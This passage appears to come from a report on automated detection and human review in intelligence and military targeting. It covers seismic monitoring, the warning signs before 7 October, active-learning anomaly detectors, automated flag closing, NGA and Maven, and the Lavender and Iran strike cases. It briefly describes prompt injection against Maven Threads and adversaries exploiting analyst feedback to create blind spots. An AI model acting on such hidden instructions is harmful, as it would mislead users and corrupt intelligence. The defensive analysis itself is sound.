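All these percentages are calculated with the analysts' list as ground truth, but the list is incomplete. In an early trial, analysts used NET-VISA to recheck three days they had already finished. It flagged 116 more events, and they accepted 42 of them, or 14 a day.

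Another technique compares new signals with a recording of an earlier event from the same place, which makes weak signals easier to recognise. *International Data Centre* (2012) used it on one series of aftershocks and estimated that the reviewed list was missing about 600 events. That figure is uncertain because the researchers extrapolated from one reference event to 15 others, and about 60% of the events the technique produced were false.

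Seismologists can also use the usual ratio of small earthquakes to large ones to estimate how many they missed. In the centre's data, Graham and Le Bras found that the number of events rises about 21-fold for each step down in magnitude. A list with 100 events near magnitude 4.5 should therefore have about 2,100 near 3.5, and if it had only 500, roughly three-quarters would be missing. The centre's list follows the expected pattern down to about magnitude 3.9, below which it has fewer events than expected. Military analysts rarely have such a rule, because there is no known ratio of small weapons shipments to large ones.

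The centre's strict list includes all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. Because there were only six, the centre can be 95% confident only that it would detect at least 61% of similar tests. The smallest was magnitude 4.1, so the six detections are little evidence that the centre would detect a weaker explosion that a country tried to hide.

*Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* considers whether the small events that followed the announced tests of 2013 and January 2016 were aftershocks or hidden tests. Finding the signals did not answer that question, so analysts could still have mistaken a hidden test for an aftershock.

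### Warning signs before 7 October 2023

The night before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, Israeli officers noticed several signs of the attack but misjudged what the signs meant. The attackers killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). The army and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, later investigated their own failures.

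The first signs came at about 9 p.m., nine and a half hours before the attack. JNS lists preparations for rocket fire, Hamas members entering tunnels, and the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. These cards would let the attackers' phones work on networks inside Israel.

According to the Shin Bet's published findings, Hamas activated 45 cards between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. The Public's Radio reports that agents discounted the activations because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time the previous year. The Jerusalem Post reports that intelligence officials reassured commanders that evening that this had happened many times before.

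Accounts differ on how many cards Hamas activated. Israel Hayom (2024) reported that it activated far more than before and over a wider area, which would make the comparison with earlier activations much less reassuring. A television programme put the number at nearly 1,000. The army and the Shin Bet called that figure false and said only dozens were activated, according to L'Orient Today.

The Shin Bet did not dismiss the danger completely. At 1 a.m. it reported that Hamas was making emergency preparations but seemed not to want an escalation. At 3:03 a.m. it warned other security agencies that the SIM cards and other signs could point to an attack. At 4:30 a.m., two hours before the attack began, its director briefed deputies, and the agency sent a small team south to prepare for a possible infiltration.

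The army's inquiry counted five warning signs that night. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officials found a plausible explanation for each, usually that something similar had happened before without an attack. They also thought leaks from a cabinet meeting might have made Hamas worry about Israeli assassinations. The unusually quiet border added to their confidence.

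Explaining each sign separately can hide how strong the evidence is as a whole. Suppose the probability of an attack on any given night was 1 in 1,000, and each sign was three times as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign would raise the probability to only 0.3%, so dismissing it would be reasonable. Five independent signs together would raise it to about 20%.

The signs were probably not independent, because a large Hamas exercise could have produced several of them at once. Investigators would need to count the earlier nights when the same signs appeared together and no attack followed to work out how strong the warning was.

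Different officers knew about different signs that night, partly because the intelligence services were protecting their sources, and no one assessed the signs together in a structured way. The army's investigators concluded that an alert would probably have followed if a single authority had seen all the evidence.

Sensor misses also occurred because Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, had concentrated on senior Hamas leaders and chosen not to track lower-ranking commanders. It therefore had no location data from the phones and radios of thousands of attackers, even after they entered Israel.

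An earlier misinterpretation made the signs harder to understand. Israel had obtained versions of Hamas's invasion plan in 2018 and 2022. According to DW, the plan, known as "Jericho Wall", called for a surprise attack on the army division around Gaza and for taking hostages. Israel Hayom (2025) reports that the Shin Bet blamed poor handling of this intelligence for the failure to treat the plan as a scenario to prepare for. Officers who had prepared for it would have had a specific alternative to the idea that Hamas was holding another exercise. Israel National News reports that a later committee also concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence.

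Even officers who thought an exercise was more likely than an attack had reason to raise the alert. By the rule described earlier, a 1% chance of attack justifies an alert if missing the attack would be more than 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. The army had stationed 671 soldiers with its Gaza division for the holiday, and commanders left their readiness unchanged. The investigators found that the army could have improved readiness without revealing its sources.

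## Retraining detectors on analysts' verdicts and automating review

If analysts keep rejecting flags on fishing boats, a detector retrained on their verdicts can rank such boats lower, so analysts spend less time on them. But the training data will also include any wrong verdicts and omit events the detector missed. Some organisations now also let software do part of the checking.

### From verdict to training data

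Developers usually turn confirmed flags into positive training examples and rejected flags into negative ones. For an object detector, they store the part of the image inside the bounding box with the analyst's label, add it to the training set and retrain the network.

NGA works roughly this way. Its associate director for operations, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, described a "virtuous data cycle" in June 2026, according to Dille of the news site MeriTalk. Computer vision helps analysts choose which images to open, analysts record their interpretations in a structured form, and NGA feeds those observations back into its AI. Troops may soon do the same in the field. Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* describes GAMBLER, a system NGA was testing in 2025 that lets soldiers build their own models from drone and hand-held sensor data. The soldiers'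 labels would fit local conditions, but soldiers in combat have little time to check them.

A single "reject" button can leave it unclear what the analyst meant. *Towards an Explainable Threat Detection Tool* (Smith-Renner, Rua and Colony, 2019) describes DAART, a system that watches for threats to military bases abroad. Operators mark each alert "Not a threat" or choose a type of threat, such as a smoke bomb. DAART starts without labelled examples, so it flags many harmless events at first. It uses the operators' verdicts to learn which anomalies are threats. An operator who marks a patch of fog "Not a threat" may still agree that the fog was unusual.

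### Active learning, one verdict at a time

In active learning, software chooses which items a person should label next. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017) describes one method, Active Anomaly Discovery. It starts with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random. Unusual items tend to end up alone after a few splits, which gives them high anomaly scores.

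The splits divide the data into regions, each with its own weight. The scores are:

a = H w

H records how strongly each region marks each item as unusual, w contains the weights, and a contains the scores. A real forest has many regions, but this hypothetical example uses three. All three weights start at 1, so a boat's first score is the sum of its three values.

| Boat | Silent transponder | Sailing at night | Close to another vessel | First score | Score after one verdict |
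|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 | already reviewed |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.02 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.08 |

Only C and E passed cargo to another vessel. The software first shows the analyst boat A, which has the highest score, and the analyst rejects it because it is a fishing boat. The software then lowers the weights that gave A its high score. In this example it subtracts half of A's value from each weight, which leaves 0.55, 0.60 and 0.95. When it rescores the other boats, C and E move to the top, so the analyst finds both by the third review instead of the fifth.

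The published method chooses the weights more carefully, as it searches for values that rank confirmed anomalies above rejected items, but it never changes the regions. If a smuggler and a fishing boat fall into the same region in every tree, they will always have the same score, no matter how many verdicts the analyst gives.

*Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (2019) tested the method on astronomical objects whose brightness changes over time. In that version, the weights change only when an expert rejects a flag. Experts examined the top-scoring objects, roughly 2% of a catalogue of real observations. With feedback, this list contained about 80% more true anomalies than a list of the same size from an ordinary isolation forest. How much a military team would gain depends on whether its false alarms are as alike as the fishing boats in the example.

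*Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (2019) gives a mathematical argument for asking the analyst about the top-ranked item. The software needs at least one true anomaly to learn from, and it is most likely to find one at the top of the list. If 2% of reviewed items are anomalies, an analyst needs 149 reviews for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, compared with 14 reviews if 20% are anomalies. The proof assumes that no verdict moves the weights further from the ideal, but a wrong verdict can do so.

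### Events that never receive a label

In the earlier example of 1,000 boats, analysts reviewed only the 78 that the detector flagged. A developer who tested the detector on those 78 boats would report 100% recall instead of 75%, because the test would leave out the ten boats the detector missed.

Retraining on the reviewed boats has the same problem, because all of their transponders went silent for more than six hours. The new detector would have no examples of crews who pass cargo with the transponder on. Labeling the 922 unflagged boats as harmless would be worse, since it would train the detector to treat the ten missed boats as normal.

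Labels from a random audit can correct this if they are weighted properly. If auditors check one unflagged boat in 20, each of their labels should count 20 times in training. They would check about 46 boats a week and find one of the missed transfers roughly every two weeks. Developers would need to collect audit results for months before the detector could learn much from them.

### Mistaken verdicts in the training data

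The analyst in that example confirmed 33 flags, six of which were false alarms. If developers train on those verdicts, 18% of their positive examples will be wrong, and the next detector may flag more boats like those six. Tests may not reveal this if the same analysts labeled the test data, because a detector that repeats their mistakes will score well.

A second reader can remove most of these errors. Suppose another analyst, equally accurate, reviews the 78 flags without seeing the first verdicts, and developers use only the flags that both confirm. If their errors are independent, the two will agree on about 24 real transfers and fewer than one false alarm, so only 3% of the positive examples will be wrong. This doubles the review time and loses three real examples. A third reader can settle disagreements between the first two. Analysts who share a misconception will still make the same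 mistakes, which is a reason to choose second readers with different training or experience.

### Rejections that bury a rare event

Correct verdicts can also do harm. Suppose a sixth boat, F, is carrying weapons to a beach at night with its transponder off. Its values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0, so its first score is 1.5, above D and E. After the analyst rejects A, F's score falls to 0.86. If the analyst then rejects B, F's score falls to 0.26, the lowest of all the boats. Both rejections were right, because A and B were fishing boats, but they led the software to give little weight to silence at night.

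An enemy could cause this deliberately by sending out harmless boats with their transponders off until analysts had rejected enough of them. Cyber-security teams have a similar weakness. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of 119 publications, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) warn that analysts overwhelmed by poor alerts adopt blanket rules to suppress them. Skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

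Labels that include the analyst's reason reduce the danger. If the analyst records "known local fishing boat" instead of just "reject", developers can train the software to recognise that fleet without changing the weight it gives to silent transponders. Smith-Renner and colleagues proposed letting operators comment on the features behind an alert and on whether the software had grouped two different kinds of event together.

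*Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* warns that a very large value for the software setting C_ξ concentrates the search where analysts have already found anomalies and discourages exploration. A team that reviews 60 flags a day could reserve five of those reviews for items from elsewhere in the ranking. It would lose a few likely hits but have some chance of seeing boat F.

### When normal behaviour changes

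A detector trained on last year's verdicts may misjudge this year's traffic. A new ferry route can cause hundreds of false alarms, and a tactic that was once rare can become common. DAART handles such changes by updating its model of normal activity whenever new sensor data arrive.

Constantly updating a detector makes slow changes hard to see. Suppose a base usually has 20 trucks, and software raises a flag when a night's count exceeds the average of the previous seven nights by more than five. If the enemy adds one truck every night, the count never rises more than four above that average. After 60 nights the base has 80 trucks and the software has raised no flag.

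The remedy is to keep old models, labelled with the dates of their training data, and score new data with both old and current models. A model trained on data from before the build-up would flag an excess of 60 trucks. It would also flag every harmless change since then, so when the models disagree, analysts should find out what changed. *Human-in-the-Loop Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Islam, 2021) presents an algorithm that detects such shifts in streaming data and then adjusts the detector.

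Ndichu and colleagues recommend training alert filters on earlier data, testing them on later data and reporting how fast their performance declines. If developers split the data at random instead, they train the filter partly on data from the period it is supposed to predict.

### Closing flags without a person

Software can also use past verdicts to decide which flags people see. It might close every flag with less than a 1% chance of being real and pass the rest to analysts.

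Suppose a detector raises 10,000 flags, of which 100 are real, and a filter closes the 8,000 lowest-scoring ones, including five real ones. Precision among the remaining flags rises from 1% to nearly 5%, and the review takes a fifth of the time. Analysts who confirm 90% of the real flags they review will find about 86 events, compared with 90 if they had reviewed everything.

A team with time for only 2,000 reviews would find the same 86 events by sorting the flags and starting at the top, so automatic closing adds no detections in this case. It mainly affects the other 8,000 flags. Analysts may come back to an unopened flag when new information arrives, but they are unlikely to reopen one marked "closed".

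As with detectors, accuracy is a poor measure of such a filter when real events are rare. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large security centre, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. The survey recommends fixing the share of real attacks that a filter may miss, then measuring how much it shortens the queue.

Another approach, called deferral, lets software confirm or dismiss the clear cases and pass only the uncertain ones to people. It works if the cases the software would get wrong are mostly ones it scores as uncertain. But a detector can be badly calibrated on unfamiliar images, and if it gives a camouflaged missile launcher a 0.5% chance of being a launcher, the software will dismiss it and no analyst will see it. A separate check for items unlike anything in the training data would catch some of these cases. Deferral also leaves people with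 mostly difficult flags, so their error rate will probably be higher than on a mixed queue.

Both methods reduce the supply of new labels. If the software closes 80% of flags, analysts give no verdict on them, and developers who use the software's decisions as training data will train the next version to repeat its errors. To prevent this, a team can mix a random sample of the closed flags into the analysts' normal queue without marking them as closed.

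### Language models that summarise detections

The former Maven official Sean Batir described using language models in the Maven Smart System to find patterns in thousands of detections. Palantir has published examples of other uses. In one, from March 2026, the platform imported detections from another company's AI, and users could ask questions about them in ordinary language. In another, a language model received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps.

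The main public claim about the value of language models is that they speed up targeting. CSIS cites an anonymous NGA official, quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, who said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Breaking Defense reported that military users went through 20 billion tokens, or fragments of words, a day during the 38-day air war against Iran in 2026. That is far too much text for people to check line by line, and neither the reported speed gain nor the token count shows how often the models were wrong.

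A summary of detections can be accurate about nearly all of them and still omit the important ones. Suppose a port produces 5,000 detections in a month, 4,990 of them routine. "Traffic was normal" correctly describes 99.8% of the detections, but an analyst who reads only that sentence will not learn about the other ten. A team can test for such omissions by planting a few unusual detections and counting how many appear in the summary. Ordinary software should do the counting, and each statement in the summary should link to the detections behind it.

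Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how often a language model invents information, how much time it saves, and how well it resists prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text so that a model reading it will follow them. This risk is relevant to the Maven Smart System because one of its tools, Maven Threads, analyses documents that users upload, some of which could come from an adversary.

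Teams also need to repeat these tests whenever the model changes, because a replacement may leave out different things from the same 5,000 detections. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude had powered the platform's language functions, but that in 2026, after a dispute over the company's restrictions on military use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months.

### NGA's machine-generated products

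NGA already distributes some intelligence that no analyst has checked. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, said the agency marks such products with a standard border that reads "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* quotes him explaining that a labelled product "has not been touched by human hands". He wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know this so they could ask further questions.

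The label shows whether software analysed the image or only distributed the product. An automatically distributed report could still contain an analyst's work, but if the analysis was automatic, a detector's mistake could reach the reader unchecked. NGA uses software to generate the label and declined to publish an example. Whitworth did not say that the label includes an error rate. Without one, a commander would know that nobody checked the product but not how likely it is to be wrong.

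Whitworth also said a person may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. In May 2025 he had told Defense One that analysts always look for corroboration before they tell a commander or the president about a possible threat. At the time, NGA wanted to extend Maven from known objects to anomalies, such as a weapons plant that suddenly becomes very busy or falls quiet. Most such anomalies would be warning problems, so by Whitworth's list they are among the outputs that most need a human check.

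NGA does assess some models before use. In September 2024 it launched an accreditation pilot that examines how developers built and tested a model, according to NGA (2024). MeriTalk (2025) reported that NGA had accredited two models by May 2025, one from Maven and one from another intelligence organisation. Accreditation can show that a developer's tests were sound, but a model that passed them may still do badly in a new region or season.

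Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, who became NGA's director in November 2025, said in May 2026 that the agency will keep people in the loop "on decisions that matter the most" and use AI for volume, speed and pattern recognition, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'blueprint' coming soon to NGA to help 'operationalize' GEOINT* (2026). Bredenkamp promised a written framework "very soon", and Baker still described it as forthcoming in mid-June. NGA also plans to buy technology in fiscal year 2027 for "autonomous, predictive, data-centric GEOINT", combined with human-machine teaming.

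Bredenkamp did not define which decisions matter most. Approving a strike is clearly one of them. The seemingly minor decision to close a low-scoring flag can also matter, because if the flag marked a real missile launcher, nobody would consider whether to strike it.

### What automation gains and what it repeats

Growing data volumes make some automation hard to avoid. Bredenkamp told Congress in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture* (2026) that NGA's data intake will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. The same number of analysts using the same methods would then review less than a third of the share they review now.

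Current tools close only part of that gap. According to Markham (2026), in *National Security Space Programs*, NGA's automated tools do about 30% of basic analytic work. If analysts still do the other 70%, the same staff can handle about 43% more basic work than without the tools, which is much less than a tripling.

The evidence for faster detection is stronger. Citing reports from combatant commands, Markham, NGA's deputy director, testified that Maven had cut the time to detect objects of interest by as much as 80% in some cases. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now receive them in minutes, with detections already marked. But neither source compares the number of errors before and after.

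According to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), Army leaders want units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to recognise a tank in a clear image, but not to request another sensor and wait for the result.

Software is also more consistent than people. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, recalled that people who stared at video all day "get tired, they get distracted, they miss things", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). A fixed model can give an image the same score at the end of a shift as at the beginning, whereas the three Indonesian security analysts described earlier escalated between 17% and 62% of the same alerts. But a model that mistakes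 one shed for a truck will make the same mistake with every similar shed.

A second model may not correct that mistake if it was trained on the same images. Suppose a detector and an automatic checker each wrongly flag 5% of harmless boats. If their errors are independent, the checker will remove about 46 of the detector's 48 false alarms. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, about what Gottschalk and colleagues measured between image classifiers, the checker will remove only about 18. A checker that uses data from a different kind of sensor should do better.

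Few studies have tested automated review under working conditions. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small number of the 87 studies at the core of their survey tested a system in a working security centre. Many of the others used public datasets or simulations. The survey also found persistent gaps in testing against deliberate deception and in new environments, where a detector and its checker are most likely to fail together.

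## Flags and human checks in military operations

Combat is harder to study than a security centre. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Much of what the public knows about Maven in combat comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, whose book *Project Maven* (2026) draws on hundreds of interviews.

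In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) notes that the programme has a classified budget and has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Kraus also suggests that Manson's sources may sometimes have given her a curated view. Many later articles rely on the book, so when they agree, they are often repeating one source.

### Maven's reported accuracy

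The Maven team first fielded its algorithms in December 2017. One searched video from ScanEagle drones in the Middle East. A week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which took the figure from Defense One.

Special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some value from it, but Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were wrong. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first models were less than 30% accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%.

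These figures may all be right, because they come from different places and "accuracy" can mean either recall or precision. A detector can find 80% of the vehicles in a video even if most of its flags are wrong.

The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to a summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, while analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere. The summary does not give the number of images or how often Maven or the analysts reported an object that was not there.

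How much the software helps depends on how analysts use it. If the 84% for analysts and the 60% for software are shares of real objects found, and their errors are independent, analysts and software that both search every image will together find 94% of the objects. If analysts check only the software's detections, they will confirm 84% of 60%, or about 50%, which is fewer than they would find alone in the same images. Checking only detections finds more objects overall only if the software lets analysts cover at least 1.7 times as many images, a modest increase for a force that leaves much of its video unwatched.

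The 60% figure is out of date, but no comparable number has replaced it. NGA later claimed that its models meet or exceed human performance, but gave no percentage. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) said "we all want a report card" and that nothing in targeting was more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. Whitworth then offered speed as the best measure of the year's progress, saying the models' processing delay had improved by 80%, but this doesn't show whether they make fewer mistakes.

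Other evidence suggests that performance still varies with the task. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discussed an attempt to adapt Maven's algorithms to run on drones and recognise Chinese warships. The algorithms sometimes recognised a destroyer, but Manson said the effort partly failed because the software was hard to fit to different drones and the algorithms never arrived on time.

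People can also notice a detector's decline before anyone calculates an error rate. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews with soldiers and contractors, describes how members of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it across different conditions. The corps tested new versions in exercises every 90 days, so soldiers had regular contact with the developers. A unit that receives a finished model without such contact may notice the same decline but be unable to do much about it.

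### Successes in a raid and in Ukraine

Kraus reports that during one live US raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. The flag clearly added something to human review, but this is a single anecdote from a period when most detections were wrong, and there is no count of how often the software flagged bushes with no one in them. Soldiers on a raid might still reasonably want such a detector, since missing a gunman is far worse than taking an unnecessary second look.

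The best-documented success was in Ukraine. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Maven's algorithms performed poorly because they were not adapted to snow or tanks. American staff gathered more satellite images and pressed technology companies to improve the algorithms, sometimes overnight. According to Bateman and Manson, the staff used the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as training data, after which the software began to find targets.

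By May, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest", a name meant to avoid implying that the United States was itself fighting Russia. These points often included a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day, or about one every five and a half minutes.

Ukraine kept acting on the retrained system's output during the war, which is good evidence that the system was useful but weaker evidence that it was accurate. The totals count what the Americans sent, and no public record shows how many of the 267 points were real Russian equipment, how many the Ukrainians rejected or how many they hit. Ukrainian troops may have had to do some checking themselves because the locations were slightly imprecise, but Manson said that in some cases they responded within seconds of an American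 detection.

One officer told Manson about rapidly agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That pace may be sensible for a clear image of a tank column, where one look can be enough to judge ten detections, but a reviewer who has stopped checking would behave the same way. Supervisors could tell the difference by planting a few wrong detections in the queue and seeing whether the officer accepts them.

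Warnings about future events are harder to score. In Afghanistan, a US team built a system to predict where insurgents would attack. *Raven Sentry Employing AI for Indications and Warnings in Afghanistan* describes it as an attempt to help analysts process large volumes of information faster. If commanders respond to a correct warning by sending troops, and the insurgents then stay away, the warning will look like a false alarm. To account for this, the team would have to compare places that received extra troops with similar places that did not.

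### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an article by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm.

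The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. It blew off the right arm of a third man, Barakat, and partly disabled his left hand. Barakat told NPR that the three were friends on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

The detector correctly identified a vehicle on the road. Standard scoring would count this as a hit, and it was valuable because people had missed the vehicle. The dispute is over who was inside and what they intended. Farm workers driving home and fighters coming to al-Baghdadi's aid could produce the same box on the screen, so the detection gave no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

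Choosing between them would have required other evidence, such as where the vehicle had come from, whether its occupants were armed and how much traffic normally used that road at night. The commander may have had very little time to get it, because the raid was about 300 metres away and a vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 36 seconds. No public account describes what the commander or the helicopter crews checked before they fired.

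Barakat's injuries and the names of the dead have been public for years, but evidence of Maven's part in the attack emerged only in 2026 and comes from Manson's reporting. If that reporting is right, the men might have driven home had the software missed them too, though the same detection might have saved American lives had they been fighters. In either case, finding more vehicles gave the people on the ground more decisions to make but no information about who was a threat.

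People also make fatal identification errors without AI. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, a US drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team later claimed the ten would have lived if the project had not been delayed. A detector might have saved them if it had shown the crew people they had overlooked. But Barisha is a reason to doubt the claim, because even a detector that finds every car and pedestrian cannot determine whether a driver is an enemy.

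### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

Maven also reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). Maven's developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

Airwars compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The table shows its counts, as Bot Mutiny reports them, and the deaths per strike calculated from them.

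| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times or more |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

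Even the increase per strike could be partly chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. A gap of this size would not be surprising in samples this small if the true risk had stayed the same.

The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike, even if software played no part.

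The dates further weaken the comparison. The looser rules began before December 2017, so they already applied to some of the "before" strikes. The special operators in Somalia initially disconnected Maven, so some of the "after" strikes presumably took place without it.

Part of Maven's purpose is to find more targets. If it succeeded, some of the 89 additional strikes, and any deaths they caused, happened because of Maven, even if each strike was no more dangerous than before. Simply adjusting for the number of strikes would therefore be a mistake, because it could leave out those deaths. The Pentagon could investigate this by comparing strikes with and without AI under the same rules, but outsiders do not know which strikes used AI.

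Counts of civilian deaths also differ. For all the years it covers, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions killed 91–167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five. The Airwars estimate includes incidents that at least two credible sources reported, so it depends on what local people and journalists can record.

Field investigations suggest that the official count of civilian deaths was too low. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes, at a time when US Africa Command said its air strikes had killed no civilians. Those five strikes are not a random sample, so their death rate cannot be used to estimate the total for all strikes.

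An official inquiry can also establish whether personnel followed procedures without establishing whether they identified the target correctly. The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon investigation into a 2018 strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child. The investigators acknowledged both deaths but found that the personnel had followed standard procedures. If so, the procedures allowed the error. It is not publicly known whether Maven had any part in the strike.

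Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somalia figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven increased harm either. When asked about the findings, a Palantir spokesperson said Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. The reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, includes no error rate and no comparison of strikes with and without the software.

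### Lavender and the 20-second check

The most detailed allegations about hurried review concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender, an AI-supported system, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that the army knew about 10% of these identifications were wrong. The officers also said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

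If the 10% error rate applied to Lavender's whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, so the software would have wrongly flagged about 0.17% of those who were not members of armed groups. That is about 20 times the false-alarm rate of the NSA's second SKYNET forest. Yet 90% of Lavender's flags would have been correct, because such members were far more common in Gaza than couriers were among Pakistani phone users.

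A precision of 90%, meaning that one in ten flags is wrong, would be excellent for a list of leads, but the errors are much more serious when the next step is to bomb the flagged target.

The reported check could have removed few of the errors. Nearly all members of the two groups' armed wings are men, so finding a woman's name would reveal a mistake. But most of the people wrongly marked were probably men, and the check could not distinguish them from men who were correctly marked. Even if half of the mistaken entries had been women, removing them all would have lowered the error rate only from 10% to about 5%.

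A longer review was feasible, though labor-intensive. Spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, or 37 days for 50 people working ten-hour shifts. One person could get through the list in about 206 hours at 20 seconds per name.

The 10% figure is uncertain. According to the investigation, it came from a manual check of several hundred names. If the sample was 300 names, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 14% because of sampling error alone. The checkers also relied on the army's own intelligence, so they would have missed any error that appeared in both the intelligence and the software's output.

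The Israeli army disputed this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must independently check whether each target meets the legal definition and the army's own rules.

The two accounts differ partly over what to call the system, since a database can include software-generated scores, but they conflict directly over the quality of human review. The officers spoke anonymously, and a rule requiring an independent examination does not show that one took place in every case. The army has not published records that would settle the question, such as how long reviewers kept each file open and what evidence they looked at.

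### A thousand targets in a day

US forces, with help from the Maven Smart System, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the system existed. In Bateman and Manson's interview, Manson put the total at about 6,000 targets after ten days and 7,800 by late March.

Central Command told Manson that it used AI tools to help generate points of interest, and its commander said publicly that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Manson added that language models such as Claude were speeding up the steps around finding targets in images, but were not finding the targets themselves. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson reported that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards.

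A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, and 5,000 averages one every 17 seconds. These averages don't measure how long a person spent on each target, because many teams worked in parallel and planners had prepared some targets before the war. Analysts can check fixed sites, such as bases, months in advance. Time pressure is greatest for mobile targets, such as missile launchers, which may leave before a second sensor can observe them.

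A force can check targets carefully even at this pace if it assigns enough people. Reviewing each of 1,000 targets for half an hour takes 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for about 42 analysts. Whether anyone did this is unknown. The US military says commanders always make the final decision, but Manson told GZERO Media that the process behind those decisions now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding.

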